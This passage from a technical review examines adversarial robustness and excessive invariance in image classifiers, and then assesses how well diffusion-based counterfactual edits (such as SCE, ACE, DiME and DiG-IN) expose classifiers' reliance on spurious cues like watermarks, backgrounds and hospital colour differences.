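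The conflict at the halfway point arises only if the training set contains both photographs, or very similar ones. The diffusion edits were not in the training set. They show that such pairs are plausible under the generator, but not how many real pairs exist. The problem at budgets above 1 arises with only the photograph of the 1 in the training set, because there is then no photograph of the 7 to counteract it in training.

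The distances Yeats and colleagues measured may also be too short, because the diffusion method failed on some SVHN photographs. A failed edit that left the digit unchanged would probably be close to the original and still be included in the measurements.

Training may have collapsed because it started with too large a budget. When Tramèr and colleagues combined adversarial training with rotation and shifting on MNIST, training didn't converge at budgets of 0.25 or more unless they began at 0.2 and raised the budget gradually. Yeats and colleagues do not report trying this on SVHN. If a gradual increase let training succeed at 0.5, conflicting labels, which they propose as a hypothesis, could not be the main cause of the collapse.

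### Attack images that no longer fit their labels

The standard robustness benchmark for CIFAR-10 lets an attack change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range and treats the original label as correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether people would still choose that label. They first trained a robust classifier that got 73.71% of the attacked test images right, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the classifier had got wrong.

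The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people who labelled it gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the classifier. One attacked photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who labelled it.

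If people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, so an estimated 10% or so of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because people also mislabelled some of the same photographs before the attack. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The estimate also relies on only three people, all from the research team, who are a small and unrepresentative group.

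Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit by training many robust classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitting a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. Without the invalid images, their classifier's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

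These results support one part of the argument about excessive invariance. Changes within a standard budget can alter what people see in photographs as well as in digits, so the assumption behind adversarial training, that such changes preserve the class, is sometimes false. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training create invalid images.

But the invalid images do not show that robust classifiers miss changes of class. The attack searched for images on which the classifier's prediction changed, and in the 39% just mentioned, people's labels changed too. The benchmark counts the new prediction as an error, although it may be correct. A classifier that missed the change would have kept the original label and been scored as correct. Any such cases would be among the 7,371 images that nobody relabelled.

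Benchmark scores have risen little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust classifiers listed on RobustBench, the main public ranking. In July 2026, the top classifier on this CIFAR-10 test scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on untouched images. The newest of the 98 classifiers then listed for the test dated from 2024. The ranking still treats the original label as correct, so it can't detect excessive invariance.

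Bunzel's figures also show that much of the accuracy loss in Yeats and colleagues' experiment was avoidable, at least with small budgets. With an L2 budget of 0.5, their classifier lost 8.2 percentage points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The 20 classifiers that RobustBench lists for that budget lost an average of 3.5 points compared with standard networks of the same or similar architecture, though some used additional training data. If nearby images of other classes made the loss inevitable, better training could not have reduced it this far. Larger budgets may be different, since more of those images fall within the budget.

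### Are brittle features meaningless to people?

Adversarial training is supposed to make a classifier ignore brittle features, but the one Yeats and colleagues tested also ignored changes that gave the picture a new meaning. They conclude that brittle and meaningful features overlap considerably.

They direct this against a theory that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had proposed. On this theory, adversarial examples exist because photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. A standard classifier uses these patterns because they work. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the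 worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes up to a fixed norm. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a classifier on photographs that appear to have the wrong labels. They changed each CIFAR-10 training image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. When they chose the target classes at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, where guessing would give 10%. They also tried giving each class a fixed target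 class, so that a classifier that learned from the visible content would get ordinary photographs wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The imperceptible changes must therefore contain information that helps to classify real photographs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the basic finding is well supported. Researchers disagree about whether it explains all adversarial examples, and whether the features are incomprehensible to people, as Ilyas and colleagues say.

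Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if an allowed change can reverse it, whether or not anyone can see the change. If the allowed changes are large enough to turn a 1 into a 7, the stroke that distinguishes the two digits is a non-robust feature, even though people can see it. Whether non-robust features are meaningful therefore depends on the size of the allowed changes. Ilyas and colleagues used changes so small that people still recognised the original class. Many of the SVHN edits had an L2 norm of about 1, which is enough to draw a stroke. The two findings can both be true because they concern changes of different sizes.

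Other studies also provide evidence that even small adversarial changes are not entirely meaningless. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They did much better than chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes brittle features that are only artefacts of a dataset from those that respond to small patterns entangled with robust ones. For instance, a detail of fur texture might look like noise by itself but still be part of a cat's visible texture. This argument came three years before Yeats and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

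Others doubt that features explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that non-robust features are genuine features, describing them as noise-like and meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds by attacking one network and running the altered images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the others' outputs also changed, the attack had probably altered a feature of the data; otherwise, it had found a quirk of the first network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

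When attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were limited to 1/255 per colour value, about half of the successful ones were bugs, meaning they had almost no effect on the other four networks. At 8/255, nearly all the successful attacks also affected the other networks. Adversarial training protected against bugs and also made the shared features harder to change. The smallest L2 change that altered these features enough to fool the network averaged 0.38 for the standard network and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one.

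Crawford and colleagues agree that robust and brittle features are entangled. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network can become fairly robust without adversarial training if its training images contain only the features that a robust network uses. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment, the new network resisted 42.2% of attacks at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network resisted 61.6%. Their analysis indicates that the new network had returned to brittle features, which they take as evidence that robust features are partly built from brittle ones. This makes the overlap more plausible, but it doesn't show that the brittle features mean anything to people.

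### Other explanations for the diffusion results

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues points to a weakness in how Yeats and colleagues checked their edits. If CIFAR-10 contains predictive patterns that people can't see, a diffusion model trained on it may learn them, and guidance towards "cat" may add them to a photograph of a dog. A standard classifier would then label the image "cat" and a robust classifier would label it "dog", which is the result Yeats and colleagues observed. But a person would still see a dog, so the robust classifier would be right. Agreement from a standard classifier is therefore not enough to show that an edit really changed the class.

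Human labels could show whether an edit changed the class. The most useful images to label would be those on which standard and robust classifiers disagree, and the people labelling them should not know the target class. Yeats and colleagues inspected edits by eye and published examples, but they did not measure how often people would give an edited image its new label. Some edits may also be ambiguous blends of two classes, for which the original label is still reasonable. The strong guidance makes this less likely, but the pull towards the original image counteracts the guidance.

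Low contrast could also explain the link between confidence and distance. Replacing the object in a low-contrast photograph takes a smaller change in pixel values, so the edits will be closer to the original. A robust classifier may also recognise the object less reliably, because the allowed perturbations are large compared with the contrast. Low contrast could therefore produce the correlation even if no image of another class had affected training. Yeats and colleagues don't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of images of other classes. Distance also leaves 61% of the variation in confidence unexplained on CIFAR-10 and 76% on SVHN.

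The results also do not mean that robust classifiers are more invariant in every respect. Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible networks had no adversarial training, yet an image could change completely without affecting their scores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for images that differ widely but have the same effect on part of a network. Those it found for robust networks were easier to interpret on average than those for a standard network, and other robust networks tended to recognise them. Tramèr and colleagues cite similar earlier findings about the internal features of robust networks. They see no contradiction, because their own claim concerns the final prediction and changes of limited size.

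Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one architecture, one kind of attack and two datasets. Their robust classifiers were also much less robust than the best available. Under attacks with a budget of 0.5, theirs classified 54.73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the 20 classifiers that Bunzel reviewed for that budget averaged 76.36% under a stronger set of attacks. Researchers could test whether these stronger classifiers also keep the original label after the same diffusion edits.

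## Can the edits expose reliance on spurious cues?

If removing only the watermark from a photograph flips the classifier's prediction, the classifier relied on the watermark for that photograph. The same reasoning applies to a background. Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Ordinary test accuracy often hides the problem because the test photographs usually contain the same cue as the training ones.

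In practice, edits rarely change only one thing, and nobody can tell from looking at them which cues they have missed. The fair test is a classifier trained on images in which researchers planted a spurious cue themselves, so that they know what the edits should show.

### Tags, squares and hospitals

In June 2025, Bender and colleagues planted spurious cues in three sets of images to test whether counterfactual edits could expose a classifier's reliance on them. They compared their method, SCE, with DiME, FastDiME and ACE.

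The first set contains CelebA faces with a mark like a copyright tag added to the bottom right corner, so that the tag correlates with smiling. The tag varies little in appearance and position, which makes it easier to learn than the position of the corners of a mouth.

The second set, called Square, consists of artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background. The true class depends on whether the square is brighter than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the brightness of the background also predicts the class. Bender and colleagues chose a cue that covers many pixels because a search that favours small edits may overlook it.

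The third set comes from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. All the malignant patches come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The two hospitals' images differ in colour, so a classifier can separate the classes without recognising cancer.

### Measuring what the edits are worth

A flip rate doesn't show whether the edits contain useful information about the cue. Bender and colleagues therefore tested whether the edits could help to repair the classifier. They used counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a procedure that Bender had introduced with other colleagues in 2023. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe its steps:

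1. A counterfactual method edits the training images until the classifier's prediction flips.
2. A teacher decides whether each edited image really shows the new class. In practice this would be a human expert, but in the experiments another program plays the part.
3. If the true class has not changed, the program adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. It discards edits that did change the class.
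4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged collection.

Suppose the classifier stops predicting "smiling" when an edit removes the tag from a smiling face. The teacher still labels the face as smiling, so the edited image is added to the training data as a smiling face without a tag. With enough of these images, the tag no longer predicts the label.

Bender and colleagues then measured accuracy on test images in which the cue does not go with the class, and calculated

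$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

The gain is the fraction of errors that the procedure removes. If a classifier gets 40 of 100 images wrong, a gain of 69.6% leaves about 12 errors. A negative gain means the classifier got worse. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate first and the gain second.

| Images and classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
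|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | 88.5% / 3.0% | 57.5% / 8.3% | 34.0% / 37.8% | 94.0% / 69.6% |
| Tagged faces, vision transformer | 90.0% / −0.4% | 75.0% / 0.2% | 59.0% / 16.0% | 66.5% / 30.9% |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 31.9% / 9.3% | 24.0% / −3.3% | 3.4% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 93.4% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 93.0% / −3.8% | 77.5% / 16.3% | 56.5% / 7.0% | 53.0% / 22.0% |

On the tagged faces, DiME and SCE flipped the ResNet-18's predictions about equally often, but adding DiME's edits to the training data removed 3% of the classifier's errors, while adding SCE's removed about 70%. ACE flipped far fewer predictions than DiME, but its edits were much more useful. Only 12.4% of DiME's flips carried over to a distilled copy of the classifier, compared with 55.9% of ACE's and all of SCE's, so most of DiME's edits probably exploited quirks of the original network and left the tag in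 place. Training on a smiling face that still has its tag does not weaken the link between smiles and tags.

On Square, Bender and colleagues could check directly whether the edits changed the planted cue. They divided the rate at which edits changed the dominant feature, here the background, by the rate at which that feature dominated the classifier's decision. A faithful method should score about 100%. SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7% and FastDiME 7.4%. DiME scored 0%, even though it flipped nearly a third of the predictions.

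Camelyon17 was the hardest test. DiME had the highest flip rate but made the classifier worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate and improved the classifier most, but 78% of the errors remained. Adversarial noise probably does not explain the remaining errors, since all of SCE's flips carried over to the distilled copy. However, SCE failed to flip 47% of the predictions, so many patches yielded no edit to learn from. The planted link between hospital and label was also perfect, so a generator trained on the same patches would never have seen malignant tissue in the other hospital's colours.

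### Making the second edit different from the first

A classifier may use several cues, and an edit that removes one of them can leave the others undetected. DiME, FastDiME and ACE can produce a second edit only by starting again with different random noise, which often leads to the same change. SCE instead locks the directions of earlier edits. If the first edit to a photograph removed a bow tie, the second has to change something else, such as a hat. SCE applies the lock both to the generator's internal representation and to the pixels, where it uses the repainting step to restore the locked areas.

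The program then groups the edits from the whole dataset by the direction of their changes and shows the user the groups with the largest average change first. SCE found only one or two distinct edits per photograph.

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues made two edits of each image and listed how much each edit changed the image's known features. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if both edits change the same features in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different ones. On tagged faces with the ResNet-18, SCE scored 30.9%, ACE 1.8%, and DiME and FastDiME almost zero.

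The lock had only a small effect on repair. Replacing it with random restarts on Square reduced diversity from 95.5% to 7.4%, but reduced the gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%. Square has a single planted cue, so one good edit per picture may be enough. Images with several planted cues would better test whether the lock helps, but the benchmark has none.

### What the simulated user leaves out

The teacher in this benchmark has perfect knowledge. Bender and colleagues describe the setup as a reproducible simulation of a human study. One advantage they point out is that an explanation raises the gain only if it improves the classifier, whereas human participants may prefer explanations that match what they already expect.

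But the simulated user only has to give each edited face the correct label, which it can do without detecting the tag, even if the edit is too faint for a person to see. An edited image can therefore be good training data without explaining anything to a person. The gain is better evidence that the edits change the cue than that a person would recognise the cue.

People could also do worse or better than the simulated user. A pathologist may not know how to label a patch of tissue that a generator has altered. But someone who noticed the tag could crop it out of every photograph, which would probably work better than adding edited faces one by one.

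### Repairing classifiers with very few exceptions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting a classifier. The comparison shows how much CFKD's edits help relative to methods that don't use edits, but it is not an independent test of SCE, because CFKD used SCE to make its edits and Bender worked on both studies.

The experiments used four datasets: images from the Square dataset, tissue images from Camelyon17, faces with a watermark whose opacity was correlated with smiling, and a set in which the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender. Each dataset had 1,000 images for training and validation and came in two versions. In the two-sided version, 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other lacked it. In the one-sided version, half of one class had the cue but only 2% of the other did. Each rare combination of class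 and cue therefore had only eight training images and two validation images.

The fifth set, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a naturally occurring spurious cue, follicle size. The classifier had to sort the follicles into an early stage and a growing one. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but about 83% of the early follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large.

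Before correction, the classifier for two-sided Camelyon17 was right on 99.0% of the validation images, where the cue predicted the class, and on 55.3% of balanced test images. The test accuracies below are averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

| Images | Before correction | Best of the four other methods | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two-sided | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Square, one-sided | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
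| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, two-sided | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Of the other methods, RR-ClArC usually did best. It finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, then retrains the network to be less sensitive to it. On one-sided Camelyon17 and the follicles, the best of them was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. The remaining two were P-ClArC, which removes the cue's direction from the internal features, and Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to the combinations with the highest loss.

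CFKD did best on six of the nine sets, but its lead on the follicles is too small to mean much with only about 150 test images. On one-sided Camelyon17 it brought no overall improvement, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. On two-sided Camelyon17 it removed about 52% of the errors, more than the 22% that SCE's edits removed in the 2025 benchmark. One difference is that the 2026 set contained a few exceptions to the link between hospital and diagnosis.

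The methods in this comparison also received different help. The four methods other than CFKD were told which images contained the cue. CFKD did not need that information, but its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, and anyone who had such a network would not need to repair the biased one. In practice, a person would have to replace the teacher. CFKD made four edits for every training and validation image, so this person would have to judge up to 4,000 edits in most of the sets.

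Delzer and Bender also tested whether an automatic tool could supply the cue labels. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a heat map of the areas that influenced each prediction and groups similar maps, in the hope that each group represents one strategy of the classifier. It worked well only on Square. For the blond classifiers, it produced no usable labels. In two-sided Smiling, it put 30 non-smiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only 20% of them had a bold watermark. Even these results took extensive tuning by researchers who knew the cue, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't could repeat them.

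SpRAy did find cues that nobody had planted. It grouped some Camelyon17 patches by a black bar covering part of the image, which appeared only in patches of healthy tissue, and it grouped faces in the blond sets by background colour. There were no labels for these cues, so the study could not measure how much the classifiers relied on them.

### Testing a cue that someone suspects

Users often already suspect a particular cue, for example that a heart disease classifier relies on pacemakers. Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to test such suspicions. They trained a separate classifier to recognise the cue and used it to guide an edit that added or removed the pacemaker and was meant to leave the signs of disease unchanged. They then ran the classifier under study on both versions of the image and compared its outputs. Unlike when FastDiME is used to flip a prediction, the classifier under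 study does not influence the edit.

The experiments covered four cues, all named beforehand. Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers for each cue to find out whether the test could measure different degrees of reliance. The cue appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive-class training images. At 50% the training set was balanced, so the cue gave no information about the class. The table shows the average absolute change in predicted probability after the edits.

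| Class and suspected cue | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The effect grew with the strength of the planted link in all four cases, but it was not zero at 50%, where relying on the cue would not have helped the classifiers. For the pacemaker classifier trained at 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. At 50%, both average changes were 0.02 or less. The edits still changed individual predictions, but the rises and falls cancelled out, so most of the 0.12 probably reflects side effects of editing. When testing a single existing classifier, it is therefore useful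 to look at the direction of the change as well as its size.

A weak edit can also make reliance look small. The pacemaker edits changed the output of a classifier that recognises pacemakers by 0.76 on average, but the chest-drain edits changed the output of the one that recognises drains by only 0.22. Many drains may have remained partly visible, which could explain why removing them lowered the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by just 0.04 even in the classifier trained at 100%, while adding them raised it by 0.22.

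Comparing accuracy across patient groups is a simpler test, but it can't identify which cue a classifier relies on. Weng and colleagues measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the classifier trained on images with a 100% link between pacemakers and disease, this was 0.98 on test images with the same link and 0.58 on balanced ones. If pacemakers often appeared with text markers on the X-ray, the drop could come from reliance on either. An edit that removes only the pacemaker tests its effect separately, provided the generator doesn't also alter signs of disease.

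In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein tested cues that earlier studies had found in ImageNet classifiers. Like LANCE, their program uses Stable Diffusion to turn a photograph back into noise, but it then adjusts the noise and the prompt using gradients from the classifier. For ordinary edits meant to flip a prediction, DiG-IN outlines the object and penalises changes outside it, so these edits are unlikely to reveal reliance on the background. For this test, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the background could change while the object stayed the same. They also steered the edit with a single internal unit of the classifier that earlier work had linked to the background, instead of with the predicted class.

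In one photograph of a fiddler crab, the edit that weakened the unit removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. In a photograph of a prairie chicken, removing the dry grass lowered confidence from 0.87 to 0.01. In a related experiment that started with photographs of other classes, editing the surface of the water around a fireboat raised the classifier's confidence in "great white shark" from 0.02 to 0.29, making that its prediction, although the boat was still there and no shark had appeared. These are selected examples, so they show that background alone can decide a prediction but not how often it does.

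### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

DiG-IN can also search for unknown errors by generating new images on which two classifiers disagree. The program starts with an image that Stable Diffusion makes from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by a class name. It then adjusts the noise and the prompt's numerical representation to maximise

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give class $y$ for the generated image $x$. The search needs no list of suspected cues, and it doesn't need an original photograph, so its results are not counterfactuals.

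Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a version of CLIP that chooses the class whose name best matches the picture. The images revealed that some of CLIP's errors come from the class names. CLIP mistook waffles for a "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table for a "wooden spoon", and a stone arch bridge for a "steel arch bridge". It also mistook a picture of outer space with the words "space bar" for the key on a keyboard. CLIP's confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.92 in all the examples shown, while the other classifier's was at most 0.04.

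The researchers then searched a large collection of web images for real pictures of the same kind. The real waffles, bridges and spoons they show produced the same errors, with a CLIP confidence of at least 0.94. The evidence on "space bar" is weaker, with confidences of 0.81 and 0.40. They also found that CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When they edited some of these photographs until CLIP predicted "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, which suggests that CLIP separates the classes by shape rather than material. Unlike the misclassification, this explanation has not been tested on real photographs.

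Disagreement between classifiers can only reveal errors that they don't share. When the researchers compared two classifiers trained on ImageNet, one labeled a generated image of an empty wine glass "goblet" and the other labeled it "red wine". If both had labeled it "red wine", there would have been no disagreement to steer the search toward this image.

Jeanneret and colleagues found cues more simply, by looking through the edits ACE made to CelebA-HQ faces. Besides the frown that made one classifier predict "old", they noticed that edits towards "smiling" often raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. To test this, they ran the classifier on a real person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and it predicted "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. The make-up test is better controlled because it changes one feature of the same face, while a person with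 high cheekbones differs from other people in many ways.

SCE's second edits led to a similar discovery in a classifier for blond hair. One edit changed the hair colour, but another flipped the prediction by altering features associated with gender. Bender and colleagues had not planted this cue, but it is plausible because blond hair and gender are already correlated in CelebA's labels. Delzer and Bender strengthened that correlation for their two-sided training set, and the classifier trained on it was right only 38.2% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

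## Does the edit reflect the classifier or the generator?

Suppose an edit darkens a blond woman's hair, makes her face look more masculine, and flips the prediction from "blond" to "not blond". The classifier may have responded to the hair, the face, or both. The generator may have changed the two together only because hair colour and gender are correlated in its training photographs. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) note that a counterfactual can reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the kinds of image the generator has learned to make, or artefacts of the search, and that these are difficult to tell apart. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about methods that search the code of a separately trained encoder, because that code may not match the features the classifier uses.

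### Attributes that change together

Let $h$ be how blond a person's hair is and $g$ how feminine the face looks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier calculates the score $3h - 2$ and predicts "blond" when it is positive, so it ignores $g$. A photograph with $h = g = 1$ has a score of 1. If the generator always changes the two attributes by the same amount, the score reaches zero once both have fallen by one third, which makes $g$ look relevant. Lowering $g$ alone would show that it has no effect, but this generator can't make that edit.

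A second classifier uses both attributes, with the score $3h + 2g - 4$. The same photograph again has a score of 1, and several different edits would bring it to zero.

| Edit | Fall in $h$ | Fall in $g$ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 edit | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Smallest L2 edit | 0.231 | 0.154 | 0.385 | 0.277 |
| Edit by the generator that changes both equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.283 |

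The smallest L1 edit changes only hair colour, $h$, because one unit of $h$ lowers the score by 3 and one unit of $g$ lowers it by 2. Someone who saw only this edit would not learn that the classifier also uses $g$. The smallest L2 edit changes both cues, in proportion to their weights. Which cues the edit changes therefore depends on the choice of distance, and it also depends on the units. If one unit of $g$ covered twice as large a change in the face, its weight would be 4, and the smallest L1 edit would change only $g$.

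The generator's edits have the same direction for both classifiers and differ only in size, so it is impossible to tell from the direction which classifier uses $g$.

Real edits have the same ambiguity. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) show edits by ACE, the method that attacks a classifier through a diffusion filter. To change "young" to "old", ACE put dark patches on some women's chins. The researchers attribute the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. But the classifier and the diffusion model both learned from such data, and the edited pictures don't show which is responsible. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022), which uses a generator to score each attribute's effect on a classifier, acknowledges that its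 method doesn't effectively separate these effects.

### Edits that the generator cannot make

For the second classifier, lowering $g$ from 1 to 0.5 without changing the hair brings the score to zero. If the generator has never learned to combine very blond hair with a less feminine face, the search won't find this edit. Its absence would then be a result of the generator's training data and would not be evidence about the classifier.

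Kelly and colleagues found signs of such a restriction when they edited medical images with a GAN. They measured how much the images in each collection differed from one another before and after editing. The GAN's edited images were far more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one simple change and applied it to almost every image. A user would then never see other changes that might also have flipped the predictions. A diffusion model showed a similar tendency on photographs of skin lesions, but on brain scans its edited images differed from one another more than the originals did. Kelly and colleagues note that the classifier may have contributed to the GAN's narrow pattern by relying on a simple shortcut.

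A failed edit is therefore informative only if the generator can make the change. A separate classifier for the feature can check this, as in the tests that added and removed pacemakers.

### One route for one image

Even if a generator could make any realistic change, each edit would show only one way to change the classifier's prediction. *DISSECT* (2021), an earlier method, generates several counterfactuals for each image because different ones can reveal different biases, which a single explanation may miss.

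The edit that flips a prediction can also depend on the photograph, so a single edit may not reveal the classifier's whole rule. Suppose a classifier predicts "blond" if a person has either light hair or heavy make-up. For someone with heavy make-up and dark hair, removing the make-up flips the prediction, and a viewer might conclude that the classifier ignores hair. For someone with both light hair and heavy make-up, removing the make-up doesn't flip the prediction unless the edit also darkens the hair.

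It helps to separate three claims that people make on the basis of an edit.

| Claim | Meaning | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Changing the feature in this image changes the classifier's output. | Change only that feature. As a control, leave it alone and change whatever else the original edit altered. |
| Reliance | The feature influences the classifier's predictions on ordinary images. | Run the classifier on many real photographs in which the feature and the class do not go together. |
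| Mechanism | A particular computation inside the network connects the feature to the prediction. | Alter the internal activity that is supposed to represent the feature, and check whether the predictions change as expected. |

A successful edit directly shows that the classifier is sensitive to the combined changes. But a classifier can be sensitive to a feature without relying on it. For example, if every face that the second classifier receives has $g = 1$, the classifier is still sensitive to $g$, but $g$ never explains why it gives two of those faces different labels.

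Edits to the input can't by themselves show how a network computes its score. A network could compute $3h + 2g - 4$ in one step, or compute $3h - 2$ in one unit and $2g - 2$ in another and add the results. Both versions give the same score for every image, so no counterfactual could distinguish them.

### Semantic abduction

One way to control which attributes change together is to state in advance which of them cause which. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Their method, published in June 2025, follows three steps from the theory of causality:

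1. Abduction: the program runs the diffusion model backwards, using the photograph's current attributes, to find the noise that would regenerate the photograph.
2. Action: it sets one attribute to a new value.
3. Prediction: it updates any attributes that depend on that one in the graph, and denoises the same noise with the new values.

The recovered noise mainly stores low-level structure, so Rasal and colleagues add a second code for high-level content. An encoder computes this code from the photograph, and it stays fixed during denoising. They call the recovery of this code "semantic abduction". Another version infers a code for each denoising step to better preserve backgrounds and individual characteristics.

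If the graph has an arrow from age to grey hair, making a person older also turns the hair grey; otherwise the hair should keep its colour. The graph turns a hidden correlation into an explicit assumption that others can dispute, but it doesn't show that the assumption is right. The framework also assumes that the unmeasured influences on different attributes are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. And a diffusion network trained on images in which two attributes nearly always appear together may still change both when only one change is requested. Rasal and colleagues describe a trade-off between making the requested change faithfully and preserving the identity of the original.

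The editing method doesn't use the classifier under study. Its edits can test the classifier's sensitivity to a named attribute, but the method doesn't search for the attributes the classifier uses. The evaluation also regenerates photographs with every attribute unchanged. Running the classifier on these regenerated images, as in the LANCE tests, would show how much of an apparent effect comes from the generator.

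### Causally guided steering

Qiao and colleagues' method, CECAS (July 2025), still searches for a flip but tries to avoid changing spurious factors. It trains an autoencoder to divide the classifier's internal features into a causal part and a spurious part. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. Like ACE, CECAS then attacks the classifier under study through a diffusion filter and finishes by repainting. During the attack, it adds a penalty if the second classifier's output changes.

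In one comparison on CelebA-HQ, CECAS flipped 97.9% of smile predictions, DiME 90.0% and ACE 77.5%. CECAS's edits also had a lower FID than ACE's (3.9 vs. 5.9). CECAS flipped more predictions than ACE on all three pairs of ImageNet classes, but the test sets were probably small, because every ImageNet flip rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, as it would be with 30 photographs per pair.

These scores don't measure whether the edits show what the classifier uses. Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors but argue that changing those factors seldom gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. For someone auditing a classifier, it often does. If $g$ is the spurious factor in $3h + 2g - 4$, an edit that holds $g$ fixed lowers $h$ by one third and gives no sign that the classifier uses $g$. If the classifier used only $g$, the method should find no edit, and only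 that failure would suggest that the classifier relies on a spurious factor.

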